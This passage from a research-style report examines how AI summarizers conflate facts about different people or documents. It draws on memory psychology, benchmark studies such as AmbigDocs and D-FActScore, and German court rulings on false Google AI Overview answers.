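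Reinitz and colleagues had argued against familiarity as the cause because errors should then rise steadily with the number of familiar parts. In their face experiment, the difference in error rates between feature faces (19%) and new faces (13%) was not statistically reliable. But each of the 48 students saw only two faces of each type, which makes a small difference hard to detect. Devitt and Foster tested 354 people on 24 words of each type and did find more errors on feature words than on new ones. The errors in recalled sentences are a better objection, because familiarity can explain why someone accepts a sentence on a test sheet but not why they compose it. Lost links may therefore matter more in writing, which is what a summarizer does, than in recognition.

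The number of parts seems to matter too. Torres-Trejo and Cansino (2016), in *The Effects of the Amount of Information on Episodic Memory Binding*, showed 30 adults pictures of objects in sets of two or three, then swapped single pictures between sets. People mistook about 25% of the altered pairs and about 31% of the altered triplets for intact sets. They recognised unaltered pairs and triplets equally well. The comparison is not quite even, because an altered triplet keeps two of its original pictures and so looks more like the original set than an altered pair, which keeps only one.

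When participants correctly noticed an exchange, the researchers asked them for the missing picture. Participants gave the right one about 30% of the time and one from an unrelated set about 29% of the time. People evidently find it easier to notice that two things don't belong together than to remember what belonged with each.

### Older adults and personal memories

Ageing weakens memory for the links between items more than memory for the items themselves, so the binding explanation predicts more conjunction errors in older people. Many experiments have found this with faces and names, people and their actions, and words, though Devitt and Foster list several exceptions for words. In their own online sample, older and younger adults accepted conjunction words about equally often, 45% and 47% of the time. An age difference appeared only when they subtracted how often each group accepted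 new words, which left 19 percentage points for the older group and 15 for the younger. The younger participants were more inclined to call any word "old", perhaps because online participants were less attentive.

Even a clear age difference would not settle which explanation is right, because older people are also worse at rejecting a false item by recalling the original ones. Proneness to conjunction errors also does not seem to be part of a general proneness to false memory. Among the younger adults, these errors correlated at 0.39 with falsely remembering a word related in meaning to a studied list, but the correlation was only 0.06 after correction for the tendency to say "old".

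People also make conjunction errors about their own lives. In 2015, Devitt, Monk-Fromont, Schacter and Addis recombined details from participants' real memories into events that had never happened. Participants later accepted some of these events as real, more often when the researchers had swapped only some of the details. A mostly accurate event with one borrowed detail is easier to believe, and the sentence about Clara Voss is false in much the same way. Devitt and Foster report that older adults are also more susceptible to this form of the error.

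### Correct inferences that mix up the details

In the experiments so far, people had no good reason to combine the studied items. In *Flexible Retrieval*, Carpenter and Schacter (2017) gave people a reason to combine them, to find out whether the process that lets people connect two experiences correctly also makes them confuse the details.

Participants saw a scene of a person with an object, such as a man with a toy truck in a room with a white couch. Later they saw a different person with the same truck in a room with a brown couch. They saw 24 such pairs of scenes, with each scene shown for ten seconds. One or two days later, they had to work out which two people were connected through a shared object. Making this connection is legitimate synthesis because the two scenes together support it.

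The researchers also asked about the background of each scene. For the first room, the options might be the white couch that was in it, a brown couch from the second room, or a grey one from neither. Participants then said which set of images the detail came from. Those who chose the brown couch and placed it in the first room, or in both rooms, had wrongly attributed a detail from one episode to the other. Participants answered these questions before the inference test for half of the scene pairs and after it for the other half.

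If people merged the scenes while studying the second one, they should confuse details more often in the pairs they could connect, even before the inference test. If the confusion came from recalling both scenes to connect them, it should appear only after the test. The table gives the share of questions on which participants attributed a detail to the other scene in the pair, counting only pairs in which they remembered who had appeared with which object.

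| Experiment | Before the test: later inference correct | Before the test: later inference wrong | After the test: inference correct | After the test: inference wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| 2 | 22% | 25% | 28% | 22% |
| 3 | 22% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| 4 | 19% | 23% | 26% | 23% |

After the inference test, participants confused more details in scenes they had connected correctly than in scenes they had not. Before the test, there was no reliable difference. The effect lasted through a thirty-minute delay in the third experiment. It also appeared in the fourth, where participants did not have to recall the original pairings of person and object before the final questions. Participants did not show the same increase in choosing details from neither scene, such as the grey couch, so a general loss of detail is an unlikely cause.

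The effect is small, three to six percentage points, and each experiment analysed only 24 people. In the first experiment, correct answers about the source also rose after a successful inference, from 17% to 23%, because participants said "unsure" less often. Some of the extra errors there could therefore reflect a greater willingness to name a source. Correct answers did not reliably rise in the other three experiments, so this willingness is less likely to explain the whole effect. Carpenter and Schacter also acknowledge that people who see scenes repeatedly might merge them during study.

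Carpenter and Schacter (2018), in *Flexible Retrieval Mechanisms Supporting Successful Inference...*, repeated the procedure with 24 people aged 65 to 85 and got an unexpected result. The older adults made more source errors overall than younger adults tested after the same delay (29% against 25%), but they made no more after correct inferences than after wrong ones. This second finding also held in a comparison with younger adults who had waited an extra day and so performed about as well as the older adults on inferences and on sources overall. Carpenter and Schacter suggest that older people recall fewer background details when they connect the scenes, so they have fewer to mix up. They call this explanation tentative because it depends on one experiment.

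If the account is right, combining sources and conflating them depend on the same process. When people recall two scenes fully enough to connect them, they can also attach details to the wrong scene. People who reason well across episodes don't necessarily have worse memories in general. *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm* (2026) suggests that the errors arise when a task requires people to connect separate experiences, and may have little to do with stable differences between individuals. If the same holds for a summarizer, discouraging it from combining documents at all would probably reduce legitimate synthesis as well as conflation.

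### What readers keep of several texts

People also combine ideas from separate sentences they have read. According to Reinitz and colleagues, Bransford and Franks found in 1971 that people would claim to have read a sentence if they had read all of its ideas in other sentences. Those sentences were closely related in meaning, so it made sense to combine their ideas, but the readers wrongly believed they had read the combined sentence.

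Researchers who study how people read several documents look at what readers retain about the documents as well as their content. *Content Integration and Source Separation in Learning from Multiple Texts* (Britt, Perfetti, Sandak and Rouet, 1999) describes four possibilities for what readers retain. The last column of the table illustrates each one with the reports about the two women named Clara Voss.

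| Representation | What the reader retains | Likely result for the Voss reports |
|---|---|---|
| Separate representations | An account of each text, with no connection between them | The reader can repeat both reports but does not notice that the suspension came six days after the leak |
| A single mix, or "mush" | One combined account without sources | The reader easily takes the leak and the suspension as facts about one woman |
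| Every fact tagged | A combined account in which each fact has a link to its source | The reader can say where every detail came from, at a high cost in effort |
| The documents model | A combined account, a record of the documents, and links for selected facts | The reader knows which report described the suspension if that seemed important |

The documents model has two connected parts. One represents the situation the texts describe, and the other represents the documents themselves, including who wrote them, why, and how they relate, such as whether one supports or contradicts another. Under this model, a reader can integrate texts well without remembering the source of every detail. A skilled reader need not remember which article gave the date of a well-known event, but should remember which side in a dispute denied responsibility.

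Because these links are selective, a reader who treats "inspector" as a minor detail may keep no link from it to the report from Ulm. But even a reader who linked every fact to the right report could still merge the two women, which is also why accurate citations do not prevent conflation.

Readers differ in how much they attend to sources. In 1991 Sam Wineburg asked eight historians and eight high-school students to think aloud while reading documents about the Revolutionary War battle of Lexington. The historians almost always considered who had written a document before reading it, and the students usually did not. The historians had far more training and knew what such documents were for, so the comparison cannot show which advantage mattered.

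Contradictions make readers pay more attention to sources. Braasch, Rouet, Vibert and Britt (2012), in *Readers' Use of Source Information in Text Comprehension*, had people read short news reports in which two sources made claims that either agreed or conflicted. When the claims conflicted, readers looked longer at the words identifying the sources, mentioned more sources in their summaries, remembered more of them, and better remembered which source had made which claim. A plausible reason is that a reader who cannot fit two claims into one account can still make sense of them as the views of two different people.

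The leak and the suspension in the reports about Clara Voss fit into one story, so a reader has little reason to ask who wrote what. Readers should therefore be less likely to blend contradictory details than compatible ones. However, Braasch and colleagues used short reports that named both sources in one text, so their results are only indirect evidence about long, separate documents.

### Predictions for a summarizer

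A model that makes errors similar to people's might not combine details the way people do. Martin-Ordas (2024), in *The constructive nature of memories in insects*, showed 25 wild bumblebees two objects that differed in colour and shape, both dipped in sugar solution, and offered them four objects a minute later. The bees most often went first to an object they had met before. When they chose wrongly, they preferred one that combined the colour of one earlier object with the shape of the other. Martin-Ordas and Smulders, discussing an earlier experiment with trained bees, point out that simple learning could produce such a preference. If a bee learns to associate reward separately with a colour and a pattern, it will be drawn to a flower with both, even without remembering any particular flower.

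The human experiments can still help in choosing which conditions to vary. Because a summarizer has the documents in view, the predictions below cover only the direction of each effect, not its size. The evidence is strongest for the effect of having to integrate items and weakest for the effect of the number of items, since experiments on sets of pictures test the parts of a memory rather than the number of documents.

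| Condition | Finding in people | Prediction for a summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Similar episodes are usually easier to confuse, but near-identical ones can make differences stand out | Conflation increases with similarity between documents, and may fall again for near-duplicates |
| Number of items | People miss more exchanges in sets of three pictures than in sets of two | Conflation increases as documents contain more people and details to keep together |
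| Shared names | A shared object lets people connect two scenes, and details then move between them | Two people with the same name produce more conflation than two with different names |
| Contradiction | Conflicting claims improve memory for who made them | Compatible details from different documents are conflated more often than contradictory ones |
| Demand to integrate | Details move between scenes after people successfully connect them | A request for one connected account produces more conflation than a request for separate summaries |

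## Controlled tests of how often models blend documents

Testing these predictions requires counting how often models conflate documents, but many published error rates for summarizers include any content that a checker could not match to a reference. In a 2024 study, for example, Belem and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to list the points that two to ten documents made about a topic. On average, up to 45% of the points in summaries of news articles and up to 75% in summaries of conversations matched nothing on the reference list.

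Belem and colleagues also read more than 700 of the points themselves, all from summaries of two documents. In the news summaries, invented content made up between 0% and 9% of each model's errors, and misrepresented details between 9% and 37%. Vague points and failures to follow the instructions were more common. They had no separate category for conflation. They also noticed that most of the points their measure wrongly counted as hallucinated merged two broad ideas. The 75% therefore probably includes some legitimate synthesis, along with an unknown amount of conflation.

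*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez et al., 2024) tested whether a summary reflects the average opinion of its sources, such as critics' reviews of a film. The models reacted too much to the order of the reviews and too little to the ratio of positive to negative ones. A summary can get that balance wrong without attaching any detail to the wrong film, so this result also provides little evidence about conflation.

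### Questions about people who share a name

Tests about people who share a name come closer, because the testers know which facts belong to whom. Lee and colleagues' AmbigDocs test includes a question about when "Senator Grundy" served in the United States Senate. Llama 2 7B answered that he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. The first dates belong to Joseph R. Grundy and the second to Felix Grundy.

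For each question, the models received up to five short Wikipedia passages about different people with the same name. The table shows the share of answers that were complete, with every person correctly labelled, and the share that Lee and colleagues classed as merged.

| Model | Complete | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27% | 21% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 20% |
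| GPT-4 | 39% | 21% |

Most merged answers may not be as bad as the one about Senator Grundy, because the category also includes answers that only fail to show which fact belongs to which person. A program classified the answers by looking for each person's distinguishing name and each correct answer anywhere in the text. It counted an answer as merged even if the answer named some of the people but not all of them.

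Conversely, the program could accept a wrong answer. If a model had given Felix Grundy's dates to Joseph and Joseph's to Felix, the program would have passed the answer as complete because it contained both names and both sets of dates. Such a swap would be a clear case of conflation, but Lee and colleagues found none in the 600 answers they read, though the models often failed to make clear whose fact was whose.

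Showing GPT-4 two sample questions with complete answers cut its share of merged answers from 21% to 13% and raised its share of complete answers from 39% to 59%. GPT-4 could apparently tell many of the people apart but did not distinguish them in its answers by default. Mistral's share of merged answers stayed at 19%.

Lee and colleagues also gave the models one passage at a time. On average, the models' answers contained 77% to 86% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 39% to 63% when they had all the passages at once. This drop does not measure blending, because a model with several passages had to report several answers and could leave some out. GPT-3.5 correctly labelled the answers it gave but left out others 47% of the time.

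### How a false biography passes a fact check

Biographies resemble summaries more than short answers do. Chiang and Lee hired annotators to score 100 biographies from each of three models, using FActScore and their own D-FActScore. The annotators also counted how many people each biography seemed to describe and how many real people its facts came from.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
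|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama 2 scored higher than Tulu on FActScore, which checks facts one at a time, but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama 2 was good at copying sentences from the retrieved passages, while Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate. FActScore therefore favoured the model that blended more.

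For example, suppose a summary of the reports about the two women named Clara Voss reads, "Clara Voss, an engineer in Lindau, reported a valve leak on 3 May and was suspended on 9 May." A checker splits the sentence into six atomic facts and looks for support for each one.

| Atomic fact | Either document | Document A only | Document B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara Voss is an engineer | Yes | Yes | No |
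| She works in Lindau | Yes | Yes | No |
| She reported a valve leak | Yes | Yes | No |
| The report was on 3 May | Yes | Yes | No |
| She was suspended | Yes | No | Yes |
| The suspension was on 9 May | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **6/6** | **4/6** | **2/6** |

The sentence scores 100% on FActScore. D-FActScore treats all six facts as claims about one woman and checks them only against document A, because the engineer described there matches the most facts. The score falls to 4/6, or 67%, because the two facts about the inspector fail.

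A correct summary receives a full score under this procedure. If it describes an engineer in Lindau who reported the leak on 3 May and an inspector in Ulm who was suspended on 9 May, the facts form two groups of four. Document A supports every fact in one group and document B supports every fact in the other, so the score is 8/8.

The size of the drop depends on how evenly the summary mixes its subjects. Suppose a summary seems to describe one person, and each of its facts is true of exactly one real person. If *p*ⱼ is the share of facts that belong to person *j*, then

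$$\text{FActScore}=1,\qquad \text{D-FActScore}=\max_j p_j$$

With two people, D-FActScore cannot fall below one half. Adding eighteen accurate facts about the engineer would raise the summary's score to 22/24, or 92%, but the summary would still describe the wrong woman as suspended. D-FActScore estimates how much of the text belongs to the wrong person, so the average scores in the table do not show how many biographies contained a conflation.

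The facts also have to be grouped correctly. Chiang and Lee built an automatic version in which GPT-3.5 grouped the facts and ChatGPT checked them. It ranked the three models in the same order as the human annotators did, but for Llama 2's biographies it found a gap of 8.9 points between the two scores, just over half the 16.4 points the annotators found. On a larger set of 500 names, also scored automatically, Llama 2 70B scored 86.4, barely above the 13B version's 86.0.

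Neither score covers false connections between facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and splitting the sentence removes the "because". Splitting would also remove the suggestion that Clara Voss lost her post for reporting a leak.

### A score for contradictory sources

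In June 2026, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, proposed checking each claim against each document separately instead of pooling the documents. A document can support a claim, contradict it or be irrelevant to it. One version of their score gives the share of claims that have both support and contradiction. Another averages the share of contradicting documents among those that take a side:

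$$\text{CS-R}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{|D^-_a|}{|D^+_a|+|D^-_a|}$$

Here *D*⁺ is the set of documents that support claim *a*, and *D*⁻ is the set of those that contradict it. A lower score is better. The measure targets answers that state one side of a disputed matter as if nobody disagreed.

Checking the documents separately does not solve the Voss problem. Document B supports "Clara Voss was suspended" and document A does not mention a suspension, so neither contradicts the claim and it receives the best possible score. Leaving the sentence whole doesn't help, because Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so both documents would support the conflated sentence. A checker might decide that "inspector" in document B contradicts "engineer", but it would then flag an accurate detail about the woman who reported the leak.

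The score works better when two namesakes have different values for the same attribute, such as state of birth. Liu and colleagues included 651 AmbigDocs items in their test set. Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as the checker, found 84% of the conflicts in those items, with no false positives.

They also applied the score to answers from GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 32B to 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Between 50% and 56% of the claims had evidence on both sides. Prompts asking for more balance changed this share by only a few percentage points. These figures measure overconfidence about disputed questions, so they cannot be used as conflation rates.

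### Old values and other people's values

Psychologists have long studied interference by teaching people one pairing, then a new pairing with the same cue, and asking for one of them. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (March 2026) gave language models a similar task. The models read a long list that repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories, with entries such as "visual art: impressionism" and, later, "visual art: baroque". Each category had between 3 and 300 values. The researchers then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category.

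They classified the errors of 54 models, 9,753 when they asked for the latest value and 5,409 when they asked for the first.

| Type of error | Asked for the latest value | Asked for the first value |
|---|---|---|
| Another value from the same category | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| No value | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| A value from a different category | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| A near match | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| An invented value | 0.2% | 0.9% |

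When the models gave a wrong value, it was nearly always one they had read, which supports treating fabrication as a separate problem. The 56.1% covers values that belonged to the right category but at another time, so it is not a rate of conflation. A summary would make the equivalent error by giving Clara Voss's previous job as her current one. The closest equivalent to conflation is a value from a different category, at 0.7%.

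That figure probably understates the risk. The meaning of the words alone would prevent many errors between categories, since "harpsichord" is an implausible answer to a question about visual art. Nothing similar prevents a model from attributing a suspension to the wrong engineer.

In human experiments of this type, new material usually disrupts memory of old material more than the reverse. All 39 models that completed every level of the test showed the opposite pattern. With 300 values per category, their average accuracy was about 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Larger models recalled the first values more accurately, but size did not reliably predict accuracy on the latest ones. Findings about interference in human memory may therefore be a poor guide to which of two documents a summarizer will favour.

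*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two types of error more directly. On a simple task with repeated updates, Qwen2.5 7B made 333 errors, and 331 of them were old values of the right variable. A second experiment used dialogues about a user's preferences in meals, music and learning. When another preference had changed just before the question and the old value had not been repeated, 16.0% of the answers were old values and 16.5% were values of a different preference. When the old value came up again near the question, old values made up between 75.5% and 94.5% of the answers. How often a model attributes a detail to the wrong thing therefore depends heavily on what it has just read.

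Multiple-choice tests may also misrepresent the errors that a model makes in a written summary. On another set of preference questions, the same model was about equally accurate when it wrote its own answers and when it chose from a list. But old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors when it wrote answers and 29.4% when it chose from a list.

Much stronger models also failed when the updates became complicated. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-release logs in which 2,048 operations moved items among 16 slots, and asked what a given slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of space before finishing on nine others. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given a plain statement of the final positions. They could read what a slot held but could not reliably work it out from a long history. A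 summarizer faces a similar task when it reads a year of reports about people who change jobs.

### Recognising a match and finding one

Before combining two passages, a summarizer has to determine whether they are about the same event or person. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, September 2026) tested a related skill by giving 14 open models pairs of texts, such as two news reports of one event or two reviews of one paper. The models had to copy out the statements that agreed, the statements that conflicted, and those with no counterpart in the other text.

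The best model, Gemma 4 31B, had an F1 score of over 75% for statements with no counterpart, 61% for agreeing pairs and 49% for conflicting ones. F1 falls when a model reports wrong items or misses right ones. The models did much better when they only had to say how two given sentences were related. A model may therefore recognise a conflict between two sentences it is shown and still miss it in two full texts.

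Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the task raised its scores by 15 to 28 points, so size is not the only limit. But the researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, and other language models produced the answer key. Human annotators agreed with 83% to 96% of the key, depending on the category. The test could not detect conflation itself, because the models only copied text and both texts in a pair always had the same subject.

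Matching records is easier still, because the model only has to compare them. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model decided whether two records described the same entity, with an F1 score of 98%. The model had instructions to answer yes if it found no conflict between the records. This rule can work when records include birth dates and identity numbers, but it would be dangerous in a summary. If the two reports about Clara Voss left out the women's occupations and towns, nothing in them would conflict, and the model would treat the two women as the same person.

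*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation researchers, tested models on 372 harder pairs of author names, each with the same surname, the same first initial and at least two co-authors in common. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet independently judged whether each pair was one person, and they agreed on only 42% of the pairs. Both were highly confident that seven pairs were one person, but they were wrong about one of these, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim. They had given more weight to the shared co-authors than to the plain difference in given names.

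### Meetings, clinics and research papers

In a meeting, each speaker is a separate source. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, tested three meeting assistants on 20 transcripts. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-4.1 mini on 15.3%. Speaker misattribution, overconfident paraphrases and unjustified statements of quantity together made up more than 60% of the failures.

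These rates are higher than ordinary questions would produce, because the researchers used a program that learned which kinds of question caused failures and asked more of them. In a comparison, 7.1% of the program's questions caused failures, compared with 2.9% of random questions. The speaker category also combines two kinds of error. One is source misattribution, such as crediting Voss's remark about the valve to a colleague. The other moves a fact from one person to another, as conflation does, for example by recording that the colleague promised to repair the valve when Voss made the promise.

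*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speaker errors from "wrong linking", in which a summary connects the wrong items. In its example, a recipe for roasted beets and potato salad becomes "roasted potato and beet salad". Annotators examined 192 of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of conversations between a person and an assistant. Most types of hallucination in the scheme appeared in roughly 15% to 30% of the summaries. Each summary covered a single conversation, so models evidently recombine details even without a second document.

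Some errors about who said what occur before the summarizer receives any text. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes speech-recognition software that attached one person's short remark to another person's longer one. A summarizer that reports such a transcript accurately will still credit the remark to the wrong person. Anyone testing a summarizer on audio therefore needs to check the transcript too.

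The clinical evidence is weaker. AI scribes draft medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) describes repeated complaints from users that the notes confused a patient's history with a caregiver's. These complaints show that the error happens but not how often, because users left no written feedback on many of the visits.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge a system's answers about research papers the scientists had written. The researchers drew up a list of error types from 68 answers. Ten other scientists then looked for errors in new answers, first without the list and then with it.

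| Error type | Closest term here | Noticed without the list | Additional scientists with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source confusion: mixing findings or methods across papers | Conflation | 3 | 2 |
| Document linking failure: no stable link between a claim and its paper | Either conflation or source misattribution | 2 | 1 |
| Reference confusion: citing the wrong paper for a piece of content | Source misattribution | 4 | 0 |
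| Made-up citation details | Fabrication | 1 | 8 |

An answer shows source confusion if, for example, it attributes a technique from one paper to an experiment in another. Only three of the ten scientists noticed such an error unprompted, even though they had written the papers. This is a count of scientists, not errors, and some may have had no such error to find. The system also used Mixtral 8x7B, a small model from 2023, so the study is more useful for its categories than for estimating how often newer models fail.

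### Similarity, load and shared names

None of these experiments varied the similarity of the documents while counting conflation, so they do not test that prediction. For every question, Lee and colleagues chose passages that shared a run of four to nine words, so they had no dissimilar passages for comparison. The mistake about the two researchers named Kim fits the prediction, but it is a single case.

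Researchers have studied the effect of load more, with mixed results. When Belem and colleagues raised the number of documents from two to ten, the rate of unmatched content changed by no more than about five points for most models and rose by up to ten for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But in the interference experiments, accuracy fell sharply as the number of competing values grew. Guo and colleagues found that models still did well on equally long texts without updates, so length alone did not cause the drop. Competition between details seems to matter more than the number of documents, but neither set of experiments directly measured how load affects conflation.

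The evidence on shared names is also incomplete. Both tests with namesakes found many errors, but every question involved a shared name. To measure how many of those errors the shared names caused, a researcher would have to rename one of the people and leave the passages otherwise unchanged. Some blending would probably remain, because in the preference dialogues a model confused meals, music and learning styles, which have nothing like a name in common.

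## Court records and audits of deployed systems

At least one court case suggests that deployed systems also conflate people who don't share a name, which tests with namesakes cannot detect. The two best-documented cases are both German and concern Google. One involves two publishers, the other a doctor. The records include the search terms, the answers and the pages that Google linked as sources, but not everything in the model's context. They can therefore establish that Google published a false combination, but not how the model produced it.

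### Two publishers and another company's invoices

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", to the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. Users who accepted the suggestion saw Google's AI Overview, a model-written summary above the ordinary results. One version began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Another listed "typical scams" and advised readers what to do about them.

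The publisher and a subsidiary asked a regional court in Munich for an injunction, and the court granted most of the request in its judgment of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026, 26 O 869/26). In these interim proceedings, the parties only had to make their claims credible, not prove them fully as they would at trial.

The clearest evidence of conflation is the overview's claim that the publisher billed people for "company listings" or "Premium Gold packages" after telephone calls that never took place. The first source the overview linked was a law firm's warning about a different company. The court found that the claim evidently came from this warning, which mentioned neither publisher.

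Google defended the overview by pointing to real complaints on review sites and forums, where customers of the publisher had described subscriptions they had paid for and not received, unfriendly service and unjustified payment reminders. If the model used these reviews, parts of the overview accurately repeated what people had written about the right company. The table sorts the main claims by what the court found about their origin, and the last column applies this report's terms.

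| Claim about the publisher | Evidence of its origin | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| It has ties to certain dubious firms | No linked page mentions such ties, and a sworn statement denies them | Conflation |
| It sends invoices after calls that never happened | A linked article about another company | Conflation |
| It lures customers into subscriptions without their knowledge | The reviews complain about service, not about unwitting subscriptions | Probably conflation |
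| It often changes names and web addresses | Google pointed to forum posts about such changes | Unclear |
| It demands payment twice, withholds paid content and ignores enquiries | Possibly reviews of the publisher itself | Unclear |
| It works with a certain debt collector | Neither side offered evidence | Unclear |

The burden of proof explains why the court banned the first five of these claims but not the sixth. German law requires whoever makes a seriously damaging factual claim to show that it is true. Anonymous reviews were not enough, so the court treated the claims about payments and enquiries as untrue, although nobody had shown them to be false. A legal finding that a statement is untrue therefore does not establish conflation. The sixth claim, about working with a debt collector, was not damaging enough to shift the burden, so the publishers had to show that it was untrue, and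 they did not.

The court also banned the general accusation of running scams, which it found was based mainly on the supposed ties to the dubious firms. Real complaints about the publisher may have made this accusation more believable, just as people more readily accept a false memory when most of its details are accurate.

On 10 February, eight days after the publishers' lawyers first complained, a search still produced much the same accusations. By the time of the judgment, the same search terms produced a different answer, which included a note that the publisher "should not be confused with" one of the dubious firms (English translation from PPC Land, 2026). Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning. Its system could evidently make the right distinction by then, but this does not prove that the model had enough information to make it in January, because the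 model, the retrieved pages or both may have changed in the meantime.

The published judgment leaves out the names of the dubious firms, so readers cannot tell whether those names resembled the publishers' or what part any similarity played.

### Another professor's conviction

The Aachen case is simpler, and its main fact is better established. Until the end of June 2026, a doctor worked as a chief physician and professor at a German university hospital. On 28 August, a colleague alerted him to a long answer about him in Google's AI Mode, a part of Google Search in which a model writes full answers. The colleague had searched for the doctor's name with "Freistellung", a word for suspension from one's duties.

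Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, reports that the answer described the doctor as a man who had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion, and left with a six-figure settlement. None of this was true of him. According to Schebitz, the model had apparently attached his name to information about another former senior employee of the same hospital, and the newspaper articles linked as sources did not mention him.

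The regional court in Aachen prohibited three versions of the answer on 24 September 2026 (8 O 268/26). It had a sworn statement from the doctor, and Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the judges themselves already knew the criminal case had been against someone else. This makes the mix-up more certain than most of the disputed claims in Munich. However, the law firm Löffel Abrar's account of the order, *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, notes that the court decided without hearing Google first. Nobody had tested the doctor's evidence in an adversarial hearing, and Google had not explained how its system produced the answer.

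The two men had the same profession and rank, probably the same employer, and both had left their jobs. None of these accounts mentions a shared name. German newspapers often withhold defendants' names. If the linked articles did so, the model had a detailed story about an unnamed professor and a named professor whose departure had no public explanation. Joining them would be like attributing a report about "an engineer" to Clara Voss because she is the only engineer in the other document.

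The search terms may also have contributed. Zhu and colleagues count the user's request among the possible sources of a false claim, and a search for a man's name with "suspension" already suggests that he was suspended. In Munich, the word "scam" could have had the same effect. But Forrester (2026) writes in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer* that searches about why the doctor had left were enough to produce the criminal allegation, and that terms such as "suspension" then brought up the longer accounts. If so, the error did not require a loaded search term, though one may have made the answer more elaborate.

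The doctor had asked Google to delete the answer on the day he learned of it, and Google declined to act. The Aachen judges thought that Google could easily have checked the complaint by entering the doctor's objections into its own model, which would have identified the error. This test is weak by itself, because a model might also change a correct answer in response to a wrong objection. Comparing the answer with the linked articles would be more reliable, since they did not contain the doctor's name.

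### A shared surname, and two roles in one story

In a Canadian claim against Google, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac alleges that an AI Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender. According to Canadian news reports from December 2025, MacIsaac traced the details to articles about another man in Atlantic Canada who shared only his surname. A First Nation cancelled one of MacIsaac's concerts because of the false information and later apologised to him.

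The reports rely on MacIsaac's account of where the details came from, so their origin remains an allegation. If his account is correct, the model could have used a first name to tell the men apart, which was not possible with the two women named Clara Voss. The case would then resemble the mistake about the two researchers named Kim.

A different error can occur when one story involves two people in different roles. Answers from Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 blamed a German court reporter for crimes that he had spent years writing about. Forrester attributes this to the reporter's byline, which put his name next to the crimes in his articles. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Microsoft could observe how the model connected his name to the crimes.

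In the Copilot case, the name and the crime could have come from the same article, so the error may not be conflation between documents. Keeping every document separate might have prevented the Aachen error, but in the Copilot case the reporter and the defendant would still have appeared together in one text.

### Liability for a statement that no source contains

German courts usually protect search engines from liability for other people's pages until someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The Munich court decided that this protection does not cover AI Overviews, because Google's model produces new statements by evaluating and combining pages. The Aachen court applied the same reasoning to AI Mode.

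One of the Munich court's arguments applies particularly to conflation. A person harmed by a false statement on a website can take action against its author. But when an overview combines accurate statements from two websites about different companies into a false one, neither website has published the false statement, so the injured company can sue only the AI system's operator. The court also rejected Google's argument that readers could check the links themselves, because the overview was complete and understandable without them.

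The court thought that Google could at least compare its overviews with the pages they were based on. The comparison would have to cover the subject of each claim as well as its content. The law firm's article does support the claim that invoices for "Premium Gold packages" exist, so the overview would pass a check for this detail alone. Chiang and Lee found this weakness in FActScore.

In a trademark case, a Berlin court took a different view of Google's role. A perfume company had objected to AI answers that listed cheaper imitations of its brands. On 1 June 2026, the court refused to prohibit the answers, holding that Google was summarizing other companies' websites and not using the trademarks in its own commercial communication (LG Berlin II, 2026, 52 O 62/26).

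The Berlin and Munich courts described AI answers differently, but they applied different laws to different kinds of text. *KI Flash* (2026), a comparison by the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the rulings do not necessarily contradict each other. The Berlin answers stayed close to the linked results, which largely supported them, whereas the Munich overviews contained some conflation, in the form of connections that no source had made.

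No higher court has resolved the difference. Google announced an appeal against the Munich judgment, as Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Forrester, citing the news site The Decoder, writes that Google then settled the case.

### Why cases do not give a rate

A conflation becomes a court case only if someone notices it, recognises it as false and knows whom it harms, and if it is damaging enough to justify legal action. The doctor in Aachen learned of the answer only because a colleague told him. If an overview credited Clara Voss the inspector with an award won by the engineer of the same name, the engineer might never find out and the inspector would have little reason to complain.

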